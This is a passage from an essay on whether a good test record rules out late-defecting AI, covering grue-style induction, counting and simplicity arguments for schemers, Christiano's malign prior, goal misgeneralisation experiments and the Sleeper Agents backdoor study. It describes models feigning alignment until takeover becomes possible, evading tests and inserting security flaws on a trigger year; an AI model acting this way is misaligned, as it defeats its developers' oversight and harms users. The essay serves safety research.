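The last difference is how much harm the refuting observation would do. Finding a blue emerald would refute the hypothesis that all emeralds are green without harming anybody. If a model's switching condition is that it can overpower its developers, the observation that would refute the hypothesis of good behaviour is the takeover itself. This puts the developers in the position of Kosoy's agent, which cannot learn which action is a trap without risking falling into it. A model that misjudges its strength might move too early and fail, which would be very informative and do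 little harm. But the developers can't count on such a mistake, and a model that has seen others fail may wait longer.

### Arvan's argument that alignment is impossible

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much more sceptical conclusion from Goodman's problem. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Arvan (2025) argues that a large language model can meet so many situations that the number of functions it might have learned is practically infinite. Researchers can test it in only a tiny fraction of those situations. In particular, no safety test has examined how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity, because no model has ever had that power.

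Arvan compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie whenever lying serves its goals. Both fit all the evidence up to that date, so Arvan concludes that no research, including research on a model's inner workings, could have shown in advance which one the model had learned.

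The date has now passed, and no AI has gained power over humanity. If the second function depends only on the date, any model that has continued to tell the truth did not learn it. If the function also requires gaining power at that exact moment, it agrees with "tell humans the truth" in every future situation. Either way, this example is no longer a threat, but functions that switch in 2027 or 2040 fit the evidence as well as before.

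The argument so far correctly shows that tests can't exclude every late-defecting function. Arvan also argues that far more misaligned functions than aligned ones always fit the evidence, and concludes that misalignment is always far more probable. This doesn't follow. In case (b), "green" had infinitely many rivals and still began with half of the probability. The number of hypotheses doesn't determine how probable they are. For that we need a *measure*, which assigns an amount of probability to each hypothesis or group of hypotheses.

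It isn't obvious that the misaligned functions are even more numerous. For each function that is honest until some date and harmful afterwards, there is another that is honest until that date and afterwards honest with a polite greeting at the start of every answer. If both sets are infinite, we may be able to pair off their members, as we can pair every whole number with an even number, although the even numbers seem to be only half of the whole numbers. (The functions that a real network can compute are finite in number. With Arvan's figure of about 1.75 trillion parameters for ChatGPT, and 16 bits for each, there are at most 2^(28 trillion) of them. A count is then possible in principle, but we would still have to ask how likely training is to produce each one.)

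The argument also applies to people. Any honest person's past fits the hypothesis that they will be honest until 2040 and then start lying, and it fits infinitely many similar hypotheses. Arvan recommends managing AI as societies manage people, with incentives for good behaviour and deterrents against bad behaviour. But expecting a deterrent to still work next year is itself an induction from past behaviour. If the number of rival hypotheses made it unreasonable to trust a model's record, it would also make it unreasonable to trust the record of deterrence.

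### The counting argument for schemers

The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a more careful argument from numbers in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. It counts goals rather than functions, and is about models that understand their own training. Such a model is a *schemer* if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to perform well, because the goal itself has to lead to the behaviour that training rewards. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since gaining power would help with nearly all of them. In this sense, there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that perform well, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

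Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, the *hazy* counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still perform well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a particular reason to think that training avoids them.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parody. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but it can do almost anything on new data and still fit its training data. "More" of the networks that fit the training data therefore fail on new data, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one of those. In practice, training usually produces networks that do well on new data.

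One of their examples is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on 992 of the problems. A function chosen at random from all those that answer these 992 correctly would have around a one in 10^(185 million) chance of getting more than half of the remaining problems right. The network still learned to solve problems it had not seen.

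Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data. In one illustration, ordinary training produced a network that was right about 98.5% of the new cases, even though many of the bad networks had weights close to its own.

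They trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which tells us to give equal probability to all possibilities when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In van Fraassen's well-known example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If we apply the principle to side length, the chance that a cube's sides are at most half a metre is 1/2. If we apply it to volume, the chance of the same outcome is 1/8, because a cube with half-metre sides has an eighth of the largest volume. Counting goals has the same problem, because nobody has said what makes two goals different or why each should be equally probable.

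A defender could try to restrict the principle of indifference. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying it only to the most fundamental variables, those that explain the others. If a model's goals explain its behaviour, this might let us apply the principle to goals but not to behaviour, which would save the counting argument for schemers and still block the parody. Belrose and Pope answer that goals are not fundamental. In their view, a network learns many habits of response to particular circumstances, and talk of its goal summarises those habits. Belrose has since explained that their case does not depend on this reply, because the counting argument already fails for anyone who rejects the principle altogether.

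Belrose and Pope's comparison with frogs resembles Goodman's riddle. A frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and where nearly all the dots are flies, aiming at either would feed it equally well. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that natural selection therefore could not explain which of the two a frog aims at. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise aim. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to produce models that do the same.

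This may be right about frogs, but it doesn't remove the problem of late defection, which we can state without mentioning goals. The functions f and g differ in what the model *does* outside training and testing. We can deny that a network has a hidden goal and still not know which of the two it computes. In one of Belrose and Pope's own examples, a hospital's planning system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system isn't scheming, but they expect that, with enough plans to choose from, it would pick something like having the staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate.

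### Answers to the critics

In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith accepts that the hazy argument isn't rigorous and asks what the critics would use instead. Suppose we know only that a man, Bob, went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to give a good deal of weight to his having gone to a Chinese one. Now we learn that he spent another evening playing golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have given the wrong answer about that evening, but this hardly shows that he avoided the Chinese restaurants. Similarly, networks do well on new data, which shows that counting gave the wrong answer in one case, but Carlsmith doubts that this alone should make us confident that training avoids schemers.

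The critics could give a stronger reply, that good performance on new data is evidence about what kind of function training tends to produce, and that schemers are not of that kind. Carlsmith finds this interesting but asks what the kind is. If training tends to produce models that do the same thing in training and afterwards, a schemer may qualify, because it pursues the same goal in both. If training tends to produce simple functions, the question is whether schemers are simple, as some people have argued.

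The evidence about new data is also limited because researchers usually test networks on cases from the same source as the training data, or one much like it. A late-defecting model does well on those cases too, by definition. The networks in the parody fail the first test, so their rarity is evidence that training rarely produces models that fail straight away. To conclude anything from this about models that would pass every such test and fail later, we need some theory of what training prefers. The evidence therefore seems too weak to justify Belrose and Pope's estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, at least without their other arguments about how networks learn.

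Another answer is that the parody counts functions when it should count programs. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a commenter defends a form of indifference by pointing out that Solomonoff's weights come from treating both values of each bit as equally likely. If we count programs in this way, we should expect a network to learn addition, because a short program can add and only a very long one can store 100 million arbitrary answers. The parody then fails, and the counting argument becomes an argument about how simple schemers are. Those defending the essay see no reason to think this reasoning about Turing machines applies to neural networks.

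That seems a fair demand, and it applies to every measure either side might propose. For a particular training procedure, the relevant measure is how often the procedure produces each kind of function, which need not match a count of goals, functions or programs. The hazy argument is most reasonable as advice for someone who knows nothing about these frequencies. It is a reason not to dismiss schemers, but it doesn't establish whether their probability is 1% or 50%, and even modest evidence about real training should soon outweigh it.

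### Whether a good record can still count for anything

John Danaher, a legal scholar, worries that the treacherous turn makes any record of good behaviour worthless. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher 2015) compares Bostrom's reasoning with a debate about God. Some suffering seems to serve no greater good, and atheists infer that it probably serves none, which would count against the existence of a perfectly good God. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so we can't judge whether suffering has a purpose by how it seems to us. Bostrom's critics, like the atheists, rely on how things seem when they propose testing an AI in a safe environment and releasing it if it seems benevolent. Bostrom's reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI might seem benevolent whatever its plans are.

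Critics of sceptical theism argue that if people can't judge whether suffering serves a greater good, someone who finds an injured child in the woods can't tell whether helping would be right. Danaher looks for a similarly unacceptable consequence in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom allows that an AI might hide its abilities, so for all we know a system that seems harmless is already waiting for a chance to turn on us. Danaher's examples, from 2015, are Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM system that had won a television quiz show.

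Danaher sees two ways to respond, and doesn't choose between them. We could treat the consequence as absurd and conclude that something is wrong with the idea of a treacherous turn. On this view, Bostrom has revived Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise and applied it only to AI, and we should ignore it as we ignore Hume's in daily life. Or we could accept the reasoning, in which case we should be more worried than Bostrom is and perhaps stop developing AI.

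The best reply is that the treacherous turn doesn't require general scepticism, even about AI. Hume's doubt applies equally to every induction, whereas the doubt about a model depends on a particular account of how the sample might mislead us. Similarly, someone who has seen only cooked lobsters can refuse to infer that lobsters in the sea are red and still trust most other inductions. The account also has to be plausible for the particular system. To deceive its engineers, Watson would have needed long-term goals, an understanding of its own situation and the ability to plan around it, and nothing about how it worked suggested that it had any of these. The hypothesis that it was deceiving them therefore deserved a tiny prior, and they could take its good record more or less at face value.

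A good record also counts against deceivers that make mistakes. Suppose a deceptive model has a 1% chance of giving itself away in each test, independently of the others. Its chance of passing a thousand tests is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If an honest model would certainly pass, a thousand passes multiply the odds in favour of honesty by about 23,000. The tie in the theorem holds only for a deceiver whose behaviour in the tests exactly matches an honest model's. Sceptical theists can exclude such mistakes because God by definition makes none, but an AI system may deceive people clumsily before it can do so reliably.

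This reply gets weaker as systems improve. A more capable model could more plausibly recognise a test and plan around it, and is less likely to slip. A thousand passes are strong evidence of honesty if a deceptive model would slip on 1% of tests, but they favour honesty by a factor of only about 1.001 if its chance of slipping is one in a million per test. Bostrom also suggests that a system could become good at deception very soon after first thinking of it.

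Danaher's complaint that the debate gives too much importance to mere possibilities is still a good one. The possibility of a treacherous turn is a reason to ask how probable it is, and Danaher grants that 5% or 10% might be enough to act on, given the stakes.

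## What a condition for defecting costs under a simplicity prior

A simplicity prior makes grue(t) improbable because its program has to contain an instruction to switch and the value of t, which takes about K(t) bits. A rule for good behaviour with an exception for late defection should likewise be longer than the same rule without the exception, so the prior would seem to count against late-defecting models.

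The parcel network is a counterexample. It sorted parcels by label colour and failed when the lamps were yellow instead of white, but no part of it refers to lamps. Its switching condition follows from a short rule and some facts about the new warehouse, so it adds nothing to the rule's length. The rule may even be shorter than the intended one, because recognising a colour is easier than reading an address.

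A deceptively aligned model doesn't need to store its condition for defecting, because it can work out when to stop behaving well from its goal and its knowledge of its developers. Training can also affect behaviour that depends on conditions the model infers. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight.

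### A date and a computed condition

Suppose four models have the same knowledge and planning ability. Describing these would take up most of each model's description, but that part is the same for all four, so we can compare the models by counting only what each one adds. Suppose that the intended goal takes 40 bits to specify, some other long-term goal takes 15, and an instruction to switch between goals takes 10. Specifying a day in the next hundred years takes about 15 bits, since there are about 36,500 to choose from. Suppose also that picking out "when defecting would succeed" from everything the model can work out takes 20 bits.

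| Rule | What the description adds | Bits | Odds of the intended rule to this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the intended goal | The intended goal | 40 | – |
| Pursue the intended goal until a certain day, then the other goal | Both goals, the switch and the day | 80 | 2^40 to 1 |
| Pursue the intended goal until defecting would succeed, then the other goal | Both goals, the switch and the condition | 85 | 2^45 to 1 |
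| Pursue the other goal throughout | The other goal | 15 | 1 to 2^25 |

These numbers are invented, apart from the length of the date. The condition in the third row takes the same number of bits whether the opportunity comes next week or in forty years. Dates usually take more bits as the range grows, but the increase is slow, and a day in the next million years takes only about 28 bits. So replacing a date with a computed condition saves little by itself, and in this example it makes the description slightly longer. Both rules are still exceptions to good behaviour, and their descriptions have to include two goals.

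The large difference is between the third row and the fourth. The two models may behave identically, but the fourth needs no instruction to behave well and no condition for stopping, because it can derive both from its goal. With these numbers, a simplicity prior favours it over the intended model by about 33 million to 1.

Small changes reverse the result. If working out how and when to pretend takes 30 extra bits, the deceptive model needs 45 bits and the intended one is favored 32 to 1. If the intended goal takes only 15 bits, the deceptive model has no advantage even without those extra bits. The comparison therefore depends on how many bits a good goal adds to a model that already understands it, and how many deception adds to a model that can already plan.

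### Hubinger's argument that simplicity favours deception

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that the numbers do favour deception. Hubinger assumes that developers will eventually train models on tasks so varied and difficult that a model can do well only if it fully understands what they want. Three kinds of model could then do equally well:

- an *internally aligned* model, which has the developers' goal as its own;
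- a *corrigibly aligned* model, which aims at whatever the developers want and uses its knowledge to find out what that is; and
- a *deceptively aligned* model, which has some other long-term goal and behaves well for the sake of it.

Hubinger compares internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive models, treating each as a body of knowledge, a procedure for planning and a goal. All three need much the same knowledge and planning, so their descriptions differ in length mainly because of their goals. The internally aligned model has to contain a full specification of what the developers want, while the corrigibly aligned model needs only a correct pointer to it. The deceptive model can have whatever long-term goal is simplest. As the developers' wishes become more complicated, only the first two descriptions get longer, so deception should eventually be the simplest way to do well.

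Hubinger thinks a pointer is hard to get right, even though it sounds simple. A duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother is usually correct, but not if people raised it. Similarly, a model might learn to serve whoever sits in a particular chair. Training would have to correct every such error, and each correction makes the pointer longer. A deceptive model avoids this problem because, as soon as it learns what the developers really want, it has a reason to do it.

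Hubinger uses "bits underwater" for the amount of extra selection developers would need to get an aligned model instead of a deceptive one. Ten bits, or odds of about a thousand to one, might be manageable, but ten thousand bits could require a fundamentally different way of training. Hubinger does not claim to know which figure is closer to the truth.

### How many bits a simpler goal could save

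In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of the 2023 report on schemers, Carlsmith tries to estimate the saving. The first difficulty is defining "simple". It could mean the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a programming language such as Python, but that length depends on the language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses, since training has a limited supply of them. He also warns against calling a model simple just because it seems probable, which would make the argument circular.

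Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters. A schemer whose goal took only one parameter would save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the network, by leaving honesty out of its goal.

Even this overstates the schemer's advantage, because a schemer has to understand honesty in order to fake it. The relevant quantity is the extra complexity needed to *pursue* something the model already understands. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take longer to learn, but it isn't clear that someone who understands both needs more machinery to pursue it than to pursue pleasure.

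If the model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to give each one its own label, so the average pointer to a goal in an efficient code takes at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal needs at most about 50 fewer parameters than a model with the intended goal, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. This estimate assumes that the pointer to the intended goal is of roughly average length. Hubinger's duckling example is a reason to doubt that assumption, because the intended goal may not match any single one of the model's concepts.

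Whether 50 bits is a lot depends on why training prefers simple models. Under weights like Solomonoff's, 50 bits multiply the odds by 2^50, about a quadrillion, so training would almost certainly select the schemer if the models were otherwise tied. Carlsmith finds another explanation most convincing, that a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other uses. In that case, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion should make almost no difference. The same estimate can therefore support Hubinger's conclusion or imply a negligible advantage, and counting bits more accurately would not resolve this.

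Another reason to doubt that a preference for simplicity extends to goals is that a goal is not usually a prediction, as Carlsmith points out. A learner that prefers simple patterns will predict better if patterns in the world tend to be simple, but there need not be a true goal for a simple one to match.

If training strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training should tend to produce schemers with that goal, even if no training task involved hydrogen. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. Prominence in training might make a goal simpler to pursue, but the intended goal is prominent too. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have somewhat simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small.

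### The cost of working it out each time

A deceptive model that doesn't store its plan has to work it out. Hubinger accepts this but distinguishes between what a network stores in its weights and what it computes while running. On this view, deception makes a model slower without making its description longer. Carlsmith is less sure, because reasoning about when to defect might need parameters of its own. Among arguments against schemers based on the finished model, Carlsmith considers the main one to be that schemers must do extra reasoning.

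Hubinger doubts that a preference for fast models would help much, because developers build larger networks so that they can compute more. In one set of translation experiments, networks just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data. This is good evidence against choosing the smallest network that fits, but weaker evidence about whether training tends to remove a few unnecessary steps of reasoning from a network of a given size.

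*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) adds that a schemer's extra machinery might gradually disappear. If defecting never makes sense during training, the parts of the network that determine when to defect never affect its behaviour, and a network without them would be simpler. Training might therefore gradually turn the schemer into a model that simply pursues reward. This effect should be strongest when the model has a specialised mechanism for defecting. If it instead uses the same general planning for defecting as for everything else, the condition adds little complexity, so training has little to remove.

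The same analysis gives some reasons for optimism. The intended motives may start with a high prior, because developers now describe the behaviour they want in documents that models learn from, and pre-training teaches models a great deal about human conduct. A motive can also survive without being the one that training rewards most. How well a motive does in training is like evidence, and the motive a model ends up with is more like a draw from the posterior than its highest point.

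### Simplicity as a property of weights

Program length is only a stand-in for whatever determines which solutions networks learn. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a measure from *singular learning theory*, a mathematical theory of learning in systems such as neural networks. Many settings of a network's weights can produce nearly the same behaviour, and by this measure a solution is simpler if small changes to the weights damage it less.

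Let U and V be two regions of possible weights, each around one solution. Write ℓ for a solution's average loss on the training examples and λ for its complexity. After n examples, Bayesian updating gives approximately

ln [P(U) / P(V)] ≈ n × (ℓ(V) − ℓ(U)) + (λ(V) − λ(U)) × ln n.

Suppose U is misaligned and V is aligned, and U's loss is 0.001 higher than V's but its complexity is 10 lower. After 10,000 examples, the first term is −10 and the second is about +92, so U is far more probable. V becomes more probable at around 117,000 examples, and is far more probable after a million, when the terms are −1,000 and about +138. Training data that correctly specify the intended behaviour can therefore still favour the wrong solution if there are too few examples.

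If a late-defecting model fits every training example as well as the intended one, the first term is zero. The second still grows with n, so more data shift the odds towards whichever solution is simpler. This is consistent with the rule that tied hypotheses keep their odds, because each solution's region contains many slightly different networks, most of which fit a little worse than the best one. More examples gradually eliminate these worse networks, and the simpler solution loses fewer of them.

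So in this theory, extra training on cases where the two solutions agree helps the late-defecting model if that model is simpler. The theory doesn't determine which is simpler. Researchers would have to estimate λ for the actual networks, and λ need not match the length of a description in words or code. The formula also describes Bayesian updating, which ordinary training only resembles.

### Training follows a path

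Networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in whatever direction most improves performance on the current examples. It never compares all the models that would fit, so a very simple model may have little chance of appearing if no series of small improvements leads to it. Hubinger calls training *path-dependent* to the extent that early differences between runs lead to different final models, and thinks both high and low path dependence are plausible.

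If path dependence is high, the order in which a model's parts develop matters more than the length of the finished model. Hubinger supposes that a model first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. If these become accurate before the model understands its own training, deception would not improve its performance, so the model should stay aligned. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely when the goal is complicated, because at first, learning about the world improves performance more than refining the goal does.

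If understanding comes first, the model knows more about what its developers want than its own rough goal reflects. Gradient descent could close this gap by giving the model a pointer to what they want. It could also make the rough goal long-term, and the model's existing ability to plan would then lead it to do what the developers want for now. Hubinger expects the second change to be easier, so he concludes that training leads to deception by default whether or not it is path-dependent.

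The weak point in Hubinger's argument is that gradient descent works in small steps, and each step towards a long-term goal has to improve performance. A model that cares only slightly about the distant future may have little reason to please its developers for the sake of that future. Knowledge gained early could also help alignment. A model that learns what people mean by honesty before it has any settled goals already has a concept of honesty that its goals can refer to. The argument is a reason to study the order in which models acquire knowledge and goals, but it doesn't establish that deception is the default.

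Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is also less definite, rating this route to deceptive alignment as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on the model's inductive biases and where people use it.

### Christiano's argument about Solomonoff's prior

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior contains late defectors, and that they might dominate its predictions in important cases. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives a clearer version of the argument. "Malign" here means that some of the prior's programs contain agents who would use its predictions for their own ends.

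1. The prior includes every program, however long it takes to run. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws.
2. Intelligent beings evolve in some of those universes.
3. Some of these beings discover how simple their universe is. They realise that someone elsewhere may be using a simplicity prior to make decisions, and that their universe is one of the hypotheses in it.
4. They work out which features of their universe a short program might read as its output. They then arrange these features to match what the person making the decision will observe, for instance by simulating that person's world.
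5. Their predictions are correct until a decision comes that they want to influence. Then they change the output.

Xu illustrates the second step with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. The rules take as few as 6 bytes in one programming language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8 bytes and a rule for reading the output 2, for a total of about 16 bytes, and allows a range of 10 to 1,000. Someone about to make an important decision might have a million bytes of observations, so specifying the universe takes few bytes compared with the data any successful program has to account for.

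An honest program also needs bits to specify the laws of our universe and the location of one particular camera in it. The simulated beings can concentrate on people who use a version of the prior that favours the beings' own universe, and who face important decisions. Xu estimates the first advantage at a factor of a million to a billion and the second at a factor of a thousand, for a total of 30 to 40 bits. These estimates are guesses, and the argument depends heavily on them.

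One obvious objection, also the usual one to grue, is that the switch makes the program longer. Xu replies that nobody has to write the switch into the program. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the beings in that universe decide when to stop telling the truth. Xu is right that the switch adds no length once the program produces such beings, but the program still has to be short enough to compete with the honest one.

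### Objections to Christiano's argument

Michael Cohen doubts that the beings could control the output, because they cannot learn from anything in their universe which parts of it the program reads. In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Cohen imagines that they know everything about their machine except 80 output instructions, each with three equally likely forms. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and no amount of intelligence would help them guess. Beings with sensible goals might therefore decide that trying would waste resources.

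Christiano replies that they don't need to know the right channel. They can ignore the ones they can't influence and try many of the others at once, for example by controlling the most energetic events in their universe. A camera on Earth is also hard for a program to find, so a deliberate signal only has to be easier to find than the camera. Even if they tried this with a probability of just 1%, they would lose only about 7 bits. That seems a reasonable answer to the claim of impossibility, but the size of the advantage remains a guess.

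Wyeth (2025) once rejected Christiano's argument, but now thinks it is not obviously flawed (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*). Solomonoff's method does not assume that the predictor is part of the universe it predicts. It would therefore assign a low probability to its observations coming from a machine on an inhabited planet instead of, say, from inside a star. The hypothesis that the machine is in a simulation run by beings who simulate only decision makers would explain this, and so would save some of the bits needed to locate its camera.

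But Wyeth also finds a source of complexity that Xu's reply leaves out, since a complete hypothesis has to specify *when* the beings interfere. They might choose moments that are easy to describe, but only finitely many moments have a description of any given length, so such moments become rarer as time passes. As more of them pass without interference, a predictor should slowly assign less probability to being in a simulation. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, suggests that the beings could stop each simulation after interfering and start another from the undisturbed history, which would keep up the total weight of the simulations.

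The argument fails if any of several assumptions is false. The beings' universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since a very late time may take many bits to specify. The beings must care about universes they will never see and have enough computing power to simulate them. They also have to predict the behaviour of someone who uses a prior that no computer can calculate. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. Xu discusses two changes that would also make the attack harder: penalising programs that run for a long time, and choosing a universal machine that outsiders could not easily predict.

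In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that the problem could extend beyond Solomonoff's prior to any powerful predictor that prefers simple explanations, considers only hypotheses about its own observations, and can reason about which universes are likely to contain simulations. That may be right in principle, but much more argument would be needed to apply it to existing neural networks.

Solomonoff's bound on total error doesn't exclude this kind of defector either. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant relies on the bound, and another answers that a program with goals can wait any length of time before making a false prediction. Both claims can be true, as the bank's twin showed.

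### Exceptions and consequences

Christiano's argument is doubtful as a forecast, but it shows that a hypothesis can predict a switch without containing an instruction to switch. A simplicity prior penalises only the length that the switch adds to the rest of the description. That length can be large if the switch has to be written in as an exception, but it is zero if the switch already follows from the rest of the hypothesis.

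For emeralds, the switch is an exception even if its condition is easy to state. A program that already models gemstone markets and the chemistry of chromium could specify "when a blue emerald would fetch the highest price" in a few bits. But the chemistry doesn't make emeralds blue at that moment, so the program also has to override the chemistry.

Some late-defecting models would be exceptions too. A model that misbehaves only when it reads a particular sequence of ten words, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, has to store about 156 bits for the words alone. A simplicity prior is a good reason not to expect such a model to arise by accident, though someone could still train one deliberately.

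A deceptive model switches to defecting because of its goal. Changing the description language can add or remove the penalty on grue, as the gruesome machine G did, but it leaves the network's goal unchanged. So the fact that "always behaves as intended" is a simple sentence is no evidence that the network lacks a goal that would make it defect.

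## What neural networks learn when the data allow two rules

Nobody has measured how many bits a good goal or a deceptive one adds to a real network. However, researchers can train a network on data that two rules fit equally well, then test it on cases where the rules differ to see which one the training procedure selected, whatever the reason.

### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. An agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so it would earn the same by following "get the coin" or "go to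 the end of the level". When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. This happened consistently across training runs.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of the levels. A script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

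A third rule, "go to the wall", also fits the training levels. The agents in the original experiment had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward to expect from each position. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there and kept going right. So one agent contained two wrong rules, and nothing in training had distinguished them from each other or from the intended one.

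Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. Their formal definition compares the probability of an agent's path averaged over agents that each pursue some goal with its probability averaged over fixed policies. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first probability is, on average, higher. In a small grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be counted as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999, while the probability for a memorised route that got stuck after the starting point changed was only 0.07. The definition concerns behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues do not claim that their agents search internally for ways to reach a goal.

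The obvious remedy is to train on levels where the two rules differ, which correspond to emeralds from after t. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to get the coin anywhere if it had appeared throughout the rightmost fifth of the training levels.

Contrary cases eliminated the wrong rule in case (b), but a network that learns by small adjustments can keep a wrong rule that usually works. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues put cheese in the top right corner, then varied its position within a region around the corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though this no longer worked every time.

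In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the developers meant "lines" and not "yellow things", and the training mazes again fit both rules.

Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn whichever substitute is easier, either because it relies on features that the network is biased towards or because it brings reward more often. For example, they rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Simplicity here means ease of learning, so Carlsmith's warning about circularity applies unless ease can be measured independently.

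### Equal scores from different networks

The CoinRun agents favoured the wrong rule in run after run. In other cases, the rule a network learns depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do equally well on new cases from the same source as the training data. Such networks may behave quite differently on cases from other sources.

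D'Amour and colleagues also give an example without a neural network, a standard epidemic model with two unknown numbers. These are the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days D that people stay infectious. At first, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 a day, the data fit both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. The first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies less than 5%. D'Amour and colleagues found fits to the same early data whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart. The starting value of D determined which fit the procedure returned.

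They then trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary test photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

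Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more in performance on images from a type of camera they hadn't been trained on than on the standard test. In another experiment, a hundred versions of BERT, an early language model, judged how similar two sentences were, and scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues also measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women, and compared this with employment statistics. The correlation was about 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others, so some relied on gender much more than others.

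D'Amour and colleagues contrast these results with cases in which the training data reward the wrong feature. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a growth they suspect is cancer, so a network that looks for ink will do well on their photographs and badly on unmarked skin. Training on those photographs pushes every network towards using the ink. CoinRun fits neither case. Running right earned no more reward than getting the coin, yet every training run produced the same rule, so the inductive bias must have determined which rule was learned.

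Like the parcel engineers, D'Amour and colleagues compared many similar networks, and their results show why one network's good performance is weak evidence about how the next will perform. But this method finds only differences that someone thinks to test for. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) therefore trains sets of models to score alike on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere, and uses the number of such models to measure how far the data are from determining a single rule. It also warns that a good score on unfamiliar data may itself be an accident. None of these networks behaved perfectly until some condition arose and badly afterwards, so they are evidence about ties between rules in general, not about late defection.

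### Behaviour that depends on the year

Experiments on language models have come closer to grue by varying the year. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This difference in behaviour persisted through safety training, including adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it.

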